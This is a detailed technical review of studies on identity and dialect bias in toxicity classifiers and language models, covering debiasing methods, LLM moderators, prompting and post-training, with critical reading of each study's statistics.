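A classifier can learn to associate an identity term with toxicity even if annotators label every comment correctly. In the Wikipedia comments that Dixon and colleagues studied, "queer" was five times as common in toxic comments as in comments overall, and "homosexual" was four times as common. "Feminist" was equally common in both, and "atheist" was slightly rarer in toxic comments, so the skew doesn't affect every term for a group that attracts hostility.

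Toxicity labels for text in African American English are often wrong. Sap and colleagues showed in 2019 that annotators tended to rate tweets containing features of the dialect as offensive. Classifiers trained on those labels were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English or came from someone who identified as African American. Annotators labelled fewer tweets in the dialect offensive when the researchers told them which dialect a tweet was probably in. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found systematic racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five collections of tweets.

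These causes need different fixes. Adding harmless comments about gay people can correct a skew in the training data, but adding tweets in African American English won't help if the same kind of annotator labels them, because the new labels will contain the same mistakes.

### Adding harmless text

To correct the skew, Dixon and colleagues took each identity term that was over-represented in toxic comments and added harmless passages containing it until the toxic share of texts with that term matched the dataset average. They did this separately for texts of different lengths, because short comments were more often toxic. The passages came from Wikipedia articles, which the researchers assumed to be harmless. In a check of 1,000 passages, 99.5% were harmless, so the method needed almost no extra labelling.

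Adding 4,620 passages, less than 4% of the original training data, cut the false positive equality difference from 74.1 to 52.9. This measure sums the gaps between each term's false positive rate and the overall rate. Adding 4,620 random passages instead raised it to 77.7, so the improvement came from the choice of passages. Accuracy on ordinary comments hardly changed (the AUC went from 0.960 to 0.959), and the equivalent measure for missed abuse also fell, from 36.7 to 30.7.

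The sums presumably cover all ten training runs, since the differences for 51 identity terms can't add up to more than 51 in a single run. If so, the average term's false positive rate differed from the overall rate by about 15 percentage points before the repair and 10 points afterwards. This is a useful improvement, but the classifier was still far from treating the terms alike.

Dixon and colleagues' classifier wasn't built on a pre-trained model. Bias may be harder to remove from one that is, since RoBERTa remained biased against "gay" after Steed and colleagues deleted comments with identity terms from the classifier's training data. But deleting those comments leaves the classifier with no examples of the word, whereas adding harmless comments that contain it provides examples that counter its association with toxicity.

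### Repairing the general model or the comments

Elsafoury and Katsigiannis (2023), in *On Bias and Fairness in NLP*, compared both places to intervene. They fine-tuned the smaller versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on Civil Comments, a set of nearly two million online comments released with *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias*. They kept the roughly 400,000 comments that people had labelled with the groups mentioned. They compared women with men, Black or Asian people with white people, and Muslims or Jews with Christians.

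They distinguish three sources of bias. Representation bias is their name for stereotypes in the general model, which they measured with CrowS-Pairs, StereoSet and SEAT. Selection bias is a difference in how often the labelled comments about each group are toxic:

selection bias = |toxic share for marginalised groups − toxic share for the other group|

If 14% of comments about Muslims and Jews are toxic and 5% of comments about Christians are, selection bias is the difference, 0.09. Overamplification bias arises when groups appear in different contexts and training exaggerates the difference. For example, if "Muslim" appears near "terrorism" in the training data more often than "Buddhist" does, a classifier might flag even a comment saying that anyone can be a terrorist. Elsafoury and Katsigiannis measured overamplification bias only indirectly, by the difference in the number of comments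 about each group.

They also changed the test set. In the original, 16% of comments about Muslims were toxic, compared with 12% of those about Jews and 5% of those about Christians. They copied each comment with the identity terms swapped, so that every group within a category appeared in the same sentences and had the same share of toxic comments. This expanded the test set from about 21,000 comments to 55,476 and narrowed most of the measured gaps. But the gap in true positive rates for religion grew in all three models. For RoBERTa, it was 0.030 on the original comments and 0.160 on the expanded set.

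### What three points can show

Before trying any debiasing, Elsafoury and Katsigiannis looked for correlations between the sources of bias and the classifiers' unfairness. For ALBERT, the false positive rate gap had a correlation of 0.984 with selection bias and 0.988 with overamplification bias. Each correlation rests on only three points, one each for gender, race and religion, so even values this high are not decisive. Recomputing the first correlation from the published scores for the three categories gives almost the same value (0.986).

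With three data points, a correlation must exceed 0.997 to be statistically significant by the usual test. Only one of the 27 correlations reported for individual models does, and about one would by chance. That correlation involves the general model's CrowS-Pairs scores, which the study considers the less important source. Selection and overamplification bias both rise in nearly equal steps from gender to race to religion, so their scores have a correlation above 0.999 with each other. Correlating them with unfairness therefore can't show which matters more.

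Elsafoury and Katsigiannis suggest that earlier researchers found no link between intrinsic bias and fairness because their test sets were unbalanced. When they pooled all three models, higher CrowS-Pairs scores correlated with larger gaps on every fairness measure, but within BERT, two of the three correlations were negative. The debiasing experiments provide better evidence than any of these correlations.

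### SentDebias before and after fine-tuning

Elsafoury and Katsigiannis tested each debiasing method in nine cases, covering gender, race and religion in each of three models. In each case, they measured the gaps between groups in true positive rate, false positive rate and AUC. The last column counts the cases in which all three gaps narrowed.

| Repair | AUC, ALBERT | AUC, BERT | AUC, RoBERTa | All gaps narrowed |
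|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.847 | 0.830 | 0.851 | |
| SentDebias before fine-tuning | 0.837–0.840 | 0.829–0.841 | 0.843–0.856 | 1 of 9 |
| SentDebias after fine-tuning | 0.421–0.524 | 0.447–0.504 | 0.520–0.561 | 5 of 9 |
| More toxic examples | 0.816 | 0.817 | 0.842 | 2 of 9 |
| Swapped identity terms | 0.848 | 0.837 | 0.873 | 6 of 9 |
| Swapped terms and more toxic examples | 0.803 | 0.810 | 0.825 | 5 of 9 |
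| Both of these and SentDebias before fine-tuning | 0.792–0.817 | 0.791–0.820 | 0.834–0.842 | 5 of 9 |

Applying SentDebias before fine-tuning narrowed all three gaps only for religion in RoBERTa, where the true positive gap fell from 0.160 to 0.100. In BERT, it widened all three gaps for religion. It probably also widened BERT's false positive gap for gender slightly, from 0.008 to 0.011. The study later gives the starting figure as 0.090, which would make the change a large improvement, but that figure is probably a misprint.

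It's also unclear how well the debiasing worked in the general models. Their CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet scores mostly fell, but their SEAT scores stayed identical to three decimal places. SentDebias is supposed to change the sentence vectors that SEAT compares, and Meade and colleagues had found that it did change SEAT scores. Elsafoury and Katsigiannis note the discrepancy without explaining it. The subtraction may not have been applied to the vectors that SEAT, and perhaps the classifier, used. The failure to improve fairness agrees with the findings of Steed and colleagues and Tokpo and colleagues, but it is weaker evidence because the debiasing may not have worked.

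Applying SentDebias after fine-tuning narrowed all the gaps in five cases, but only by making the classifiers useless. Their AUCs fell to around 0.5, which is chance level, and most of them flagged nearly everything or almost nothing. Elsafoury and Katsigiannis call the improvement misleading and advise against the method. They think the subtraction removed information about toxicity along with the bias. It is surprising that nearly all of that information was lost, since Liang and colleagues' sentiment classifier had lost less than four points of accuracy. Other implementations may therefore not fail this badly.

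### Swapping the groups in the comments

To reduce selection bias, Elsafoury and Katsigiannis made slightly reworded copies of toxic comments until about half the comments about each group were toxic. The classifiers then flagged more harmless text, and all three became less accurate. The AUC gap narrowed in eight of nine cases, but the gaps in error rates often widened.

Swapping identity terms worked much better. For every training comment about Christians, the researchers added versions about Muslims and Jews, and did the same for race and gender. The groups in each category then appeared in the same contexts and had the same share of toxic comments, without toxic comments becoming much more common overall. RoBERTa's AUC rose from 0.851 to 0.873. Its true positive gap for religion fell from 0.160 to 0.003, and its false positive gap from 0.022 to 0.001.

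For race, RoBERTa's false positive gap widened from 0.003 to 0.018 and its true positive gap from 0.011 to 0.038, while its AUC gap narrowed from 0.021 to 0.003. These gaps can move in opposite directions because an AUC computed within one group doesn't change when all of that group's scores shift together.

The comparison also averages the error rates for Black and Asian people before subtracting the rate for white people, so a small racial gap doesn't guarantee that the classifier treats each group alike. If a classifier wrongly flagged 5% of harmless comments about Black people, 1% of those about Asian people and 3% of those about white people, the gap would be zero.

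Elsafoury and Katsigiannis built the test set with the same kind of swaps as the training data that performed best. This gives swapping an advantage and may explain some of RoBERTa's higher AUC. They also didn't report how much results varied between training runs. In Tokpo and colleagues' experiments, gaps varied by 0.02 to 0.04, which is more than most of the changes in false positive rates that Elsafoury and Katsigiannis found. The improvement in true positive rates for religion is too large to dismiss as variation between runs, and it occurred in all three models. It also fits Tokpo and colleagues' results with swapped comments.

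Another problem is that swapped copies keep their original labels, which assumes that a toxic comment about one group is still toxic when it is about another. Earlier researchers had swapped terms only in harmless comments, because an insult may depend on a stereotype about a particular group. Elsafoury and Katsigiannis reply that toxic and harmless comments in their data use similar nouns and adjectives. But "terrorists" is among the ten most common of these words in toxic comments about Muslims and appears in none of the other lists, so some copies about Christians probably have labels that make little sense.

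As a final check, they measured how much a classifier's score f changes when an identity term in comment x is swapped to produce x′:

sensitivity = |mean of (f(x′) − f(x))|

For race, the sensitivity score fell from 0.032 to 0.002 in ALBERT and from 0.024 to 0.006 in RoBERTa after training on swapped comments. But because the formula averages the changes before taking the absolute value, opposite changes can cancel out. Suppose a classifier scores every comment about women 0.2 higher than the same comment about men. Changing men to women adds 0.2 and changing women to men subtracts 0.2, so a balanced mixture of the two gives a sensitivity of zero. This could be why the original ALBERT had a gender score of only 0.00007. Averaging the absolute changes would have prevented the cancellation.

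### Debiased vectors that stay fixed

If fine-tuning undoes debiasing, the debiasing should be more likely to last in static word vectors, because a developer can freeze them. Sun, Kim and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Debiasing Static Embeddings for Hate Speech Detection*, using the popular word2vec, FastText and GloVe vectors. They applied Bolukbasi and colleagues' hard and soft debiasing for gender and race, then trained a small recurrent network on top.

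They tested separately for two problems that are easy to confuse when reporting error rates for "a group". On 83,077 tweets whose authors' gender and race were known, they tested whether the classifier wrongly flagged some groups of authors more often than others. On another 44,671 posts, labeled with the group that any offensive content was about, they tested whether it missed abuse of some groups more often than abuse of others.

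The two debiasing methods often pushed the results in opposite directions. With FastText, hard debiasing made the classifier more likely to miss abuse of Black people relative to abuse of white people, while soft debiasing made it less likely. Neither change was statistically significant. Soft debiasing of FastText increased the false positive rate for women relative to men, but again not significantly (p = 0.07). The effect of hard debiasing on female authors is unclear, because the text describes a reduction while most of the reported coefficients indicate an increase.

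Only word2vec produced significant changes in missed abuse, and they were for the worse. Before debiasing, the odds of missing a post that attacked women were about 34% lower than for one that attacked men. The coefficients imply that they were about 30% higher after hard debiasing (e^(−0.42 + 0.68) ≈ 1.30), and soft debiasing had a similar effect. These findings are fragile because the p values were 0.041 and 0.042, and about one of the 18 comparisons should fall below 0.05 by chance.

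In one example of what debiasing might achieve, the classifier's hate score for a joke about an Asian burglar who does the victim's homework rose from 0.44 with the original GloVe vectors to 0.9987 after soft debiasing. But Sun and colleagues chose the posts that moved furthest towards the hate label, so their examples can't show how often debiasing helps. They also report that classifiers tended to miss fewer attacks on women, Black people and Asian people, relative to attacks on men and white people, when their vectors had lower bias scores. This is more encouraging than most comparisons of intrinsic and extrinsic bias, but it rests on only nine sets of vectors for gender and nine for race, and they found no such link for bias against authors.

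### Correcting the labels

*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared automatic debiasing with correcting the labels directly. It used about 86,000 tweets that annotators had labelled without seeing who wrote them or the surrounding conversation. The classifier was RoBERTa-large.

One automatic method trains two classifiers together. A simple one is given only a suspected shortcut, such as the number of swear words or the probability that a tweet is in African American English, while the main one is given the whole tweet. Because the simple classifier already accounts for the shortcut, training pushes the main one towards other clues. The builder then discards the simple one. AFLite and DataMaps instead keep only a third of the training tweets, on the assumption that easy examples often contain shortcuts. AFLite removes tweets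 that simple classifiers get right too easily, while DataMaps can select those that are hardest for RoBERTa to learn.

To correct the labels, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-3 translate tweets from African American English into the variety of English more common among white Americans. If annotators had labeled the original toxic but a classifier labeled the translation harmless, they changed the original's label to harmless. This changed the labels of 954 of the 8,260 tweets in the dialect that had been labeled toxic. They checked 50 of the changes by hand and agreed with 84% of them.

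| Training data or method | F1 | Harmless tweets in African American English wrongly flagged | Tweets by white authors flagged | Tweets by African American authors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.3 | 16.8% | 7.2% | 12.6% |
| Extra classifier for dialect | 92.3 | 16.1% | 7.5% | 12.6% |
| AFLite | 91.9 | 16.8% | 7.3% | 11.6% |
| Hardest third | 92.6 | 13.7% | 6.4% | 11.7% |
| Corrected labels | 91.6 | 12.7% | 6.9% | 10.6% |

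Correcting the labels gave the lowest false positive rate and the smallest racial difference in how often authors were flagged, but only by small margins. Training on only the hardest third of the examples came within a point on false positives. AFLite reduced the difference between African American and white authors from 5.4 to 4.3 points, compared with 3.7 points for the corrected labels. Even with corrected labels, the classifier flagged African American authors about one and a half times as often as white authors. The figures for authors come from 12,000 tweets without toxicity labels, so they show bias only if we assume that both groups write toxic tweets equally often.

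The test labels came from the same annotators as the training labels. If an annotator wrongly marked a friendly tweet as toxic, a classifier that correctly labels it non-toxic is marked wrong. The small fall in F1 after relabelling may therefore not mean that the classifier got worse, and the other methods' good scores may come partly from reproducing the annotators' mistakes.

Results for identity terms were mixed. Training on the hardest third of the examples lowered the false positive rate on tweets that mention minorities from 10.2% to 6.3%. The extra classifier for swear words lowered the false positive rate on tweets with profanity from 64.7% to 43.7%, but raised it to 14.0% on tweets that mention minorities and lowered overall accuracy from 94.2% to 89.7%. For slurs and other possibly offensive group names, most methods left the false positive rate near 86%. Based on the reported percentages,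 that category could contain as few as 14 harmless tweets, which would be too few to compare methods.

Zhou and colleagues present the relabelling as a demonstration and strongly advise against using it in practice, because GPT-3 had probably seen little African American English in training and its rewrites could introduce toxic language. The researchers recommend having speakers of the dialect translate and annotate the text instead. This costs more than running another algorithm, but it addresses the cause of the errors.

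### Fairer rankings and unreliable scores

A builder who can't relabel the data can change how much each comment counts in training. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, tried this on 200,000 comments from Civil Comments with DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT. Surana divided the comments into groups by identity and label, so that harmless comments mentioning Muslims formed one group and toxic ones another. Reweighting gives each comment the weight

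w = N / (G × n_g)

where N is the number of training comments, G the number of groups and n_g the size of the comment's own group. With 160,000 comments and 20 groups, a comment in a group of 400 would have a weight of 20, and one in a group of 80,000 a weight of 0.1. The other method, Group DRO, is a form of distributionally robust optimisation. After every batch it multiplies each group's weight by exp(0.001 × the group's loss), so groups with larger errors gradually count for more.

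Surana looked at calibration as well as error rates. A classifier is well calibrated if, for instance, about 80% of the comments it scores at 0.8 are toxic. The expected calibration error groups comments by score and averages the difference between the scores and the actual rate of toxic comments across the groups. Calibration matters when moderators treat scores as probabilities, for example by automatically removing everything above 0.9.

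| | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, all comments | 0.940 | 0.926 | 0.928 |
| AUC, harmless comments mentioning Muslims against other toxic ones | 0.823 | 0.910 | 0.894 |
| AUC, toxic comments mentioning women against other harmless ones | 0.954 | 0.852 | 0.926 |
| Calibration error, comments mentioning no group | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.118 |
| Additional calibration error, comments mentioning Muslims | 0.061 | 0.092 | −0.014 |
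| Additional error rate, comments mentioning Muslims | 9.3 points | 6.9 points | 7.0 points |
| Additional error rate, comments mentioning Black people | 16.7 points | 22.8 points | 14.7 points |

Reweighting and group DRO both made it less likely that a harmless comment about Muslims would score higher than an abusive comment that doesn't mention them, but both were less reliable at ranking toxic comments that mention women. Reweighting also made the scores less trustworthy for every identity group. Group DRO removed the significant differences in calibration, mainly by making the scores unreliable for everyone. This may not have been a fair test of group DRO, because comments that mention no group still held 83% of the weight.

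Another problem is that reweighting can lower the average score of harmless comments while pushing a few of them to very high scores. It lowered the mean score of harmless comments mentioning gay or lesbian people from 0.167 to 0.076, but 4.3% of these comments now scored above 0.99, whereas none had before. That is only about four comments, so the exact rate is uncertain, though the same thing happened for other groups. A site that automatically removes posts with very high scores could wrongly remove more harmless ones after reweighting.

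Many sites could send uncertain comments to human moderators instead. With ordinary training, the error rate fell from 5.35% to 0.75% when the classifier decided only the 70% of comments it was most confident about. Most of the additional error for comments mentioning Muslims disappeared once the classifier sent 20% to moderators, but at least 11 points remained for comments mentioning white people. The classifier was confidently wrong about these comments, including a harmless statistical comparison of police shootings of white and Black people. With Group DRO, sending uncertain comments to moderators raised the error rate on the rest, because the model's confidence was a poor guide to whether it was right.

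Setting a separate threshold for each group didn't solve the problem either, and it increased the additional error for Muslims from 9.3 to 11.2 points. Jin and colleagues got better results on their own tests by penalising identity terms in the final task, but they didn't measure calibration. Surana's classifier did little better than chance on another hate speech dataset, with an AUC of 0.564, so a builder can't assume that fairness on news comments will carry over to social media.

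### Large models as moderators

Large generative models can apply a site's written policy without labelled comments, but they are often too slow and expensive to run on every post. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes using them for difficult cases such as sarcasm and leaving the rest to smaller, faster classifiers. The biases of encoder models therefore still matter on sites that also use generative models.

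Generative models can also influence those smaller classifiers by labelling their training data. Kath and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Flan-T5 and OPT-IML, trained to follow instructions, labelled too little text as abusive, while LLaMA-2-Chat and GPT-3.5, which were also trained on human preferences, labelled too much. The study attributes the difference to the training. If a model's labels are less accurate for some groups, a classifier trained on them can pick up the bias without using any of the model's weights, and debiasing the classifier's own encoder wouldn't remove it.

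In Wang and Song's November 2026 identity-swap study, two of the four current models tested, Hy4 Preview and DeepSeek Flash, missed more hate against women than against other groups. Researchers had reported the same weakness in fine-tuned BERT classifiers in 2021. None of the four models missed significantly more hate against Muslims.

Wang and Song also compared the reasons the models gave for their answers. Hy4 treated "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of one individual, but called the same sentence about trans people hate speech against a group. This kind of contrast appeared in 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed hate against women. A model's stated reason may not be what caused its answer, but the pattern suggests where a moderator's instructions might need to be more explicit.

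However, explicit instructions weren't enough. When the researchers added a definition of hate speech that lists sex as a protected characteristic, Hy4's excess rate of missed hate against women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 percentage points and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6, but neither change was statistically significant. The definition didn't mention immigrants, and Hy4's excess for them rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. In some cases, the model's stated reason for its answer was that immigrants weren't on the list. A site that adds such a definition to make its moderator fairer could leave an unlisted group less protected than before.

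Some errors had little to do with which group a statement was about. MiniMax M3.1 Flash wrongly flagged 27 of 173 posts that quoted hate speech to criticise it. All four models tended to classify personal insults as hate speech even when no protected group was involved, which may reflect a broader definition of hate more than a mistake.

All four models came from Chinese companies, and Wang and Song tested them on short English sentences, so the results may not hold for other models or for real conversations. They changed only the identity term in each sentence, so they did not test whether a moderator treats a harmless post differently because its author writes in African American English.

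## Does bias carry over when a large model is prompted or turned into a reward model?

Fine-tuning on labelled data can undo debiasing or teach a classifier the same stereotypes again. Prompting skips this step and uses the weights as the developer released them, so the stereotypes in them, and any debiasing, remain. Both are therefore more likely to carry over than in the older experiments on BERT and RoBERTa. This isn't guaranteed, though, because an instruction changes what the model computes. A model that tends to continue a sentence about a doctor with "he" might still correctly identify whom a pronoun refers to when asked.

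### One score before and after prompting

Sivakumar and colleagues tested this on four instruction-tuned models from 2023 and 2024: Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion weights, Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B. They used the 3,160 sentences of WinoBias, each of which mentions two occupations and a pronoun. In half of the sentences only one occupation fits the pronoun, and in the other half either could fit.

The bias score is the same before and after prompting. For an occupation o, it is

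b(o) = share of "he" sentences in which the model picks o − share of "she" sentences in which it picks o

If a model picks "mechanic" in 70% of the "he" sentences and 30% of the "she" sentences, the difference, b, is 40 percentage points. Aggregate bias is the average absolute value of b over 40 occupations. To measure intrinsic bias, the researchers checked which occupation the model assigned a higher probability without any instruction. They then presented the same choice as a multiple-choice question, either alone (zero-shot) or after three worked examples (few-shot).

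The values of b before and after prompting correlated at 0.94 or higher in every model. In versions of Mistral and Falcon without instruction tuning, the correlation was between 0.96 and 0.98. A 2024 workshop paper that preceded the study, *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt Adapted Language Models*, reported the same minimum of 0.94. These correlations are far higher than the 0.29 to 0.44 that Kaneko, Bollegala and Baldwin found for prompting, but their models were much smaller and their intrinsic and extrinsic tests differed.

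### What the correlation leaves out

A correlation shows whether the same occupations lean the same way, but not whether the lean has become smaller. Aggregate bias changed by very different amounts:

| Aggregate bias (ideal: 0) | No instruction | Zero-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 22.0% | 9.9% | 11.2% |
| Falcon 40B | 29.5% | 28.2% | 27.1% |
| Falcon 40B, not instruction-tuned | 30.9% | 23.8% | 26.2% |
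| Mistral 7B, not instruction-tuned | 40.9% | 29.1% | 23.5% |

The instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral are missing because the paper reports the same zero-shot results for both, to two decimal places in every column. At least one set is almost certainly a copying error.

Prompting more than halved the bias of Llama 3 70B. It hardly changed Falcon's average, because Falcon's bias fell from 19.2% to 11.0% on sentences with one correct answer but rose from 39.7% to 45.4% on ambiguous ones. Part of Llama's improvement may come from the question format, since the prompted test lets a model answer "Unknown", while the test without instructions only compares the two occupations.

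The correlation can stay high even when a prompt removes most of the bias. Sivakumar and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B 100 worked examples that contradicted stereotypes, with extra examples for the occupations where the model was most biased. Aggregate bias fell from 36.9% without any instruction to 15.1%, but the correlation remained above 0.9. On sentences with one correct answer, the bias often changed direction, even for strongly stereotyped occupations such as carpenter.

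The choice of occupations also pushes the correlation up. WinoBias contains 20 jobs held mostly by men and 20 held mostly by women. Suppose b averages +40 for the first group and −40 for the second, with a standard deviation of 10 within each group, and prompting completely reshuffles the order of jobs within each group. The correlation would still be 1,600 / (1,600 + 100) = 0.94. So the correlation could be 0.94 even if prompting preserved only the model's association of the male jobs with "he" and the female jobs with "she".

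The two measurements also use the same sentences and the same weights, which makes agreement more likely. This design is reasonable for testing what an instruction changes, but it doesn't show that a developer could predict bias in another task, such as moderation, from a general test of stereotypes.

It also doesn't show cause, because Sivakumar and colleagues didn't debias the weights and then prompt the model again. They came close with Mistral, where they replaced the output of the ten most biased attention heads with its average. This lowered the bias measured without instructions from 34.1% to 27.0%, but they don't report the effect on prompted answers.

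BiasUnlearn provides some causal evidence, because its changes to the weights of a chat version of Llama made the model give fewer biased replies. Some change was to be expected, since a model's answers depend only on its weights, the prompt and some random sampling. It is still unknown how much a given reduction in intrinsic bias improves a prompted classifier.

### Religion, age and other groups

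For groups other than women and men, the study tested only Llama 3 8B, on a question-answering benchmark called BBQ-lite. A typical item describes a well-dressed and a casually dressed friend at a party, states which of them played loud music all night, and asks who was a rude guest. A group's bias score is the share of the model's selections of that group that were answers to negative questions, and 0.5 is neutral.

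With zero-shot prompting, the correlation between intrinsic and prompted scores was 0.99 for socioeconomic status, 0.98 for age, 0.81 for physical appearance, 0.69 for religion, 0.47 for sexual orientation and 0.42 for nationality. The correlation for age isn't comparable with those for categories that have more groups, so it doesn't show that stereotypes about age carry over more completely than those about nationality. The age category has just two groups, old and not old, each measured in five runs. A line fits any two points perfectly, so only variation between the runs can bring the correlation below 1. A correlation of 0.98 means that the difference between the two groups kept its direction and was large compared with the random variation. It doesn't measure how large that difference was.

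The researchers also list only the categories with statistically significant correlations, which do not include race or disability, although the full BBQ benchmark covers both. The religion result is therefore some evidence that an association with Muslims could survive prompting, but it is much weaker than the evidence the gender results provide for occupations.

### Debiasing by instruction

Stereotypes in a model's weights would matter less if a prompt could suppress them. Sivakumar and colleagues tried several kinds of debiasing prompt. Some tell the model to avoid stereotypes. In two self-correction methods, the model either explains the possible stereotypes before answering or answers a second time. Another prompt gives the model a fair-minded role and asks it to review its answer. Another replaces words in the question with neutral placeholders and then restores them, so that the model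 reasons from the facts. The last kind reverses stereotypes about unrelated jobs, with statements such as "all flutists are men" and "all drummers are women", or the same statements with "most" instead of "all".

| Prompt | Llama 3 70B: bias | Correlation | Falcon 40B: bias | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 9.9% | 0.94 | 28.2% | 0.97 |
| Instruction to be fair | 11.8% | 0.94 | 29.7% | 0.98 |
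| Explanation of stereotypes first | 9.0% | 0.92 | 30.9% | 0.97 |
| Second attempt | 10.6% | 0.95 | 29.6% | 0.97 |
| Fair-minded role and review | 9.9% | 0.92 | 30.0% | 0.97 |
| Neutral placeholders first | 6.0% | 0.88 | 18.0% | 0.93 |
| Reversed stereotypes, "most" | 18.1% | −0.74 | 12.3% | 0.58 |
| Reversed stereotypes, "all" | 29.0% | −0.80 | 15.5% | 0.87 |

Telling the models to be fair made both slightly more biased. The two self-correction methods helped a little compared with their own baselines, which were 12.7% for Llama and 32.3% for Falcon. Placeholders reduced bias the most reliably, by about a third or more in both models. Llama's accuracy on sentences with one correct answer didn't fall, but Falcon's fell from 93% to 77%, so some of its drop in bias may just reflect worse answers.

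The correlation is also a poor measure of success when stereotypes reverse. With the "all" version, the correlation was −0.80 in Llama 3 70B and 0.87 in Falcon. The study ignores the sign when rating strength, so both count as strong transfer. But aggregate bias reversed direction and almost tripled in size in Llama, while it fell by nearly half in Falcon.

On BBQ-lite, some prompts lowered the correlation by making the answers less accurate. When the prompt assigned the fair-minded role, the correlation for sexual orientation fell from 0.47 to 0.02, but accuracy also fell from 92% to 54%.

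Asking for step-by-step reasoning gave no clear benefit in pronoun resolution either. The paper describes it as the fairest kind of prompting overall, but in its table Llama 3 8B has an aggregate bias of 34.4% with step-by-step reasoning and 25.7% with three examples. Han and colleagues had found a large improvement from the same technique, but they tested it on loaded questions that a model can decline to answer, whereas a pronoun usually has a correct referent.

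Sivakumar and colleagues suggest that models with better reasoning respond better to debiasing prompts, but their results from four models give little support for this. With placeholders, the correlation fell to 0.69 in Llama 3 8B but only to 0.88 in the 70B version, which scored much higher on a reasoning benchmark. Their more modest conclusion, that no prompt worked consistently across models and groups, is well supported. Wang and Song found something similar in content moderation, where adding a definition of hate speech helped some groups and possibly harmed others.

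### What happens between pre-training and the prompt

Most people who prompt a model use one that has been post-trained. After pre-training, the developer trains the model on example conversations, then on judgements of which answers are better, and often on problems whose answers a program can check. If post-training removed stereotypes, the pre-trained model's bias would matter less to a site that prompts the final version.

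Instruction tuning seems to have a small effect on bias. It lowered aggregate bias without prompting from 40.9% to 34.1% in Mistral and from 30.9% to 29.5% in Falcon, and the pattern across occupations hardly changed (correlations of 0.99 and 0.98). *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also found less bias in instruction-tuned models (0.346) than in base models (0.432), but that comparison covers politicians, countries and companies, not social groups.

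*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tracked stereotyping across more than 780 saved versions of models. OLMo 2 1B, an openly documented model with about a billion weights, preferred the stereotype in 46.1% of CrowS-Pairs items before training and in 58.1% after 7% of pre-training. The share was 59.7% at the end of pre-training and the same after all the later stages.

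That stability is partly due to opposite shifts that offset each other in the average. During post-training, the score for race fell from 60.0% to 56.3% and the score for gender rose from 62.2% to 65.6%. Among the main categories, the score for sexual orientation changed most, from 48.4% to 40.9%, but this category has only 93 sentence pairs, so the shift comes from seven of them.

### Moving activations between models

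A score can stay the same even if the network has changed how it produces it. To look inside, Yahia and colleagues used activation patching, a way of testing which internal values affect an output. Their examples are pairs such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent". The model's preference is the average difference in log probability per word piece between the stereotyped version and the other one. The method runs each sentence three times:

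1. In the clean run, the model processes the sentence normally, and the researchers store its activations (the vectors it computes at each word and layer).
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vector for "Italy", which weakens the preference.
3. In the patched run, they repeat the corrupted run but put back one of the stored activations.

They then calculate how much of the lost preference the stored activation restores:

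share restored = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

For gender, OLMo 2 before post-training had a preference of 0.241 in the clean run and 0.145 in the corrupted run. Restoring the group word's first-layer activation raised the corrupted preference to about 0.212, recovering 70% of the loss.

To test whether post-training rewrites how a model represents the stereotype, they put the stored activation from the model before post-training into the corrupted run of the final model, and also did the reverse. The other version's activation worked as well as the model's own, which suggests that post-training had not rewritten the representation. In three model families and for three kinds of bias, the share restored in the first layer differed by at most 0.024 from the share restored by a model's own activation, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

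This result agrees with the stable scores, but it is less specific to bias than it seems. The weights before and after post-training were almost identical, with a median cosine similarity of 0.995 in OLMo 2 and above 0.999 in Qwen2.5. Activations from such similar networks might be interchangeable for nearly any concept. The study doesn't compare bias with something that post-training is known to change, such as how readily a model refuses a request. The noise removed only 40% of OLMo 2's gender preference, so the method reveals little about the rest. The patched models had only 1 to 1.5 billion weights, far fewer than in the models most sites would prompt.

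Yahia and colleagues found that ordinary post-training leaves stereotypes mostly intact, and they conclude that effective debiasing requires intervention during pre-training. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because the post-training they studied wasn't designed to reduce stereotypes. BiasUnlearn, which developers apply after pre-training, brought StereoSet scores close to the ideal of 50%. Changing the pre-training text had less effect. Across 25 mixtures of sources and filters, the StereoSet score only varied between 59.4% and 63.7%, although none of these mixtures was designed to reduce bias.

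### Differences that don't reach the answer

Bias that persists inside a model may or may not affect its decisions. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for internal differences in how three instruction-tuned models represent a user's expertise. They averaged a model's vectors for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", did the same for sentences by beginners, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction e, and a user's expertise score is how far the model's vector h for the end of the prompt lies along it:

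E = h · e / ‖e‖

They then asked the models 2,000 work-related questions, adding a remark such as "For reference, I'm a woman". The expertise scores changed with the user's stated race, gender and income, though not always in line with stereotypes. Gemma-2-9B, for instance, gave high scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income users. The reading level of the answers barely changed with race or gender, but in most professions users who said they had a high income got more complex answers.

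The direction can affect decisions. In a hiring task with 111 CVs for an IT job, Gemma-2-2B recommended 49.6% of candidates. Adding e to its activations raised this to 74.6%, and subtracting e lowered it to 24.8%. But when only the candidates' names changed, to suggest Black or white women or men, recommendation rates stayed between 46.9% and 50.5%. The other two models showed no significant gaps either.

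Fuentes and Mueller take the hiring results as a sign of hidden bias that behavioural tests miss. The body of the paper describes internal differences between groups in this task, but the appendix reports no significant differences and nearly equal average scores. The evidence for hidden differences therefore comes from the work-related questions, where users explicitly stated their group. The hiring test could also have missed a moderate gap, since each rate for Gemma-2-2B has a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

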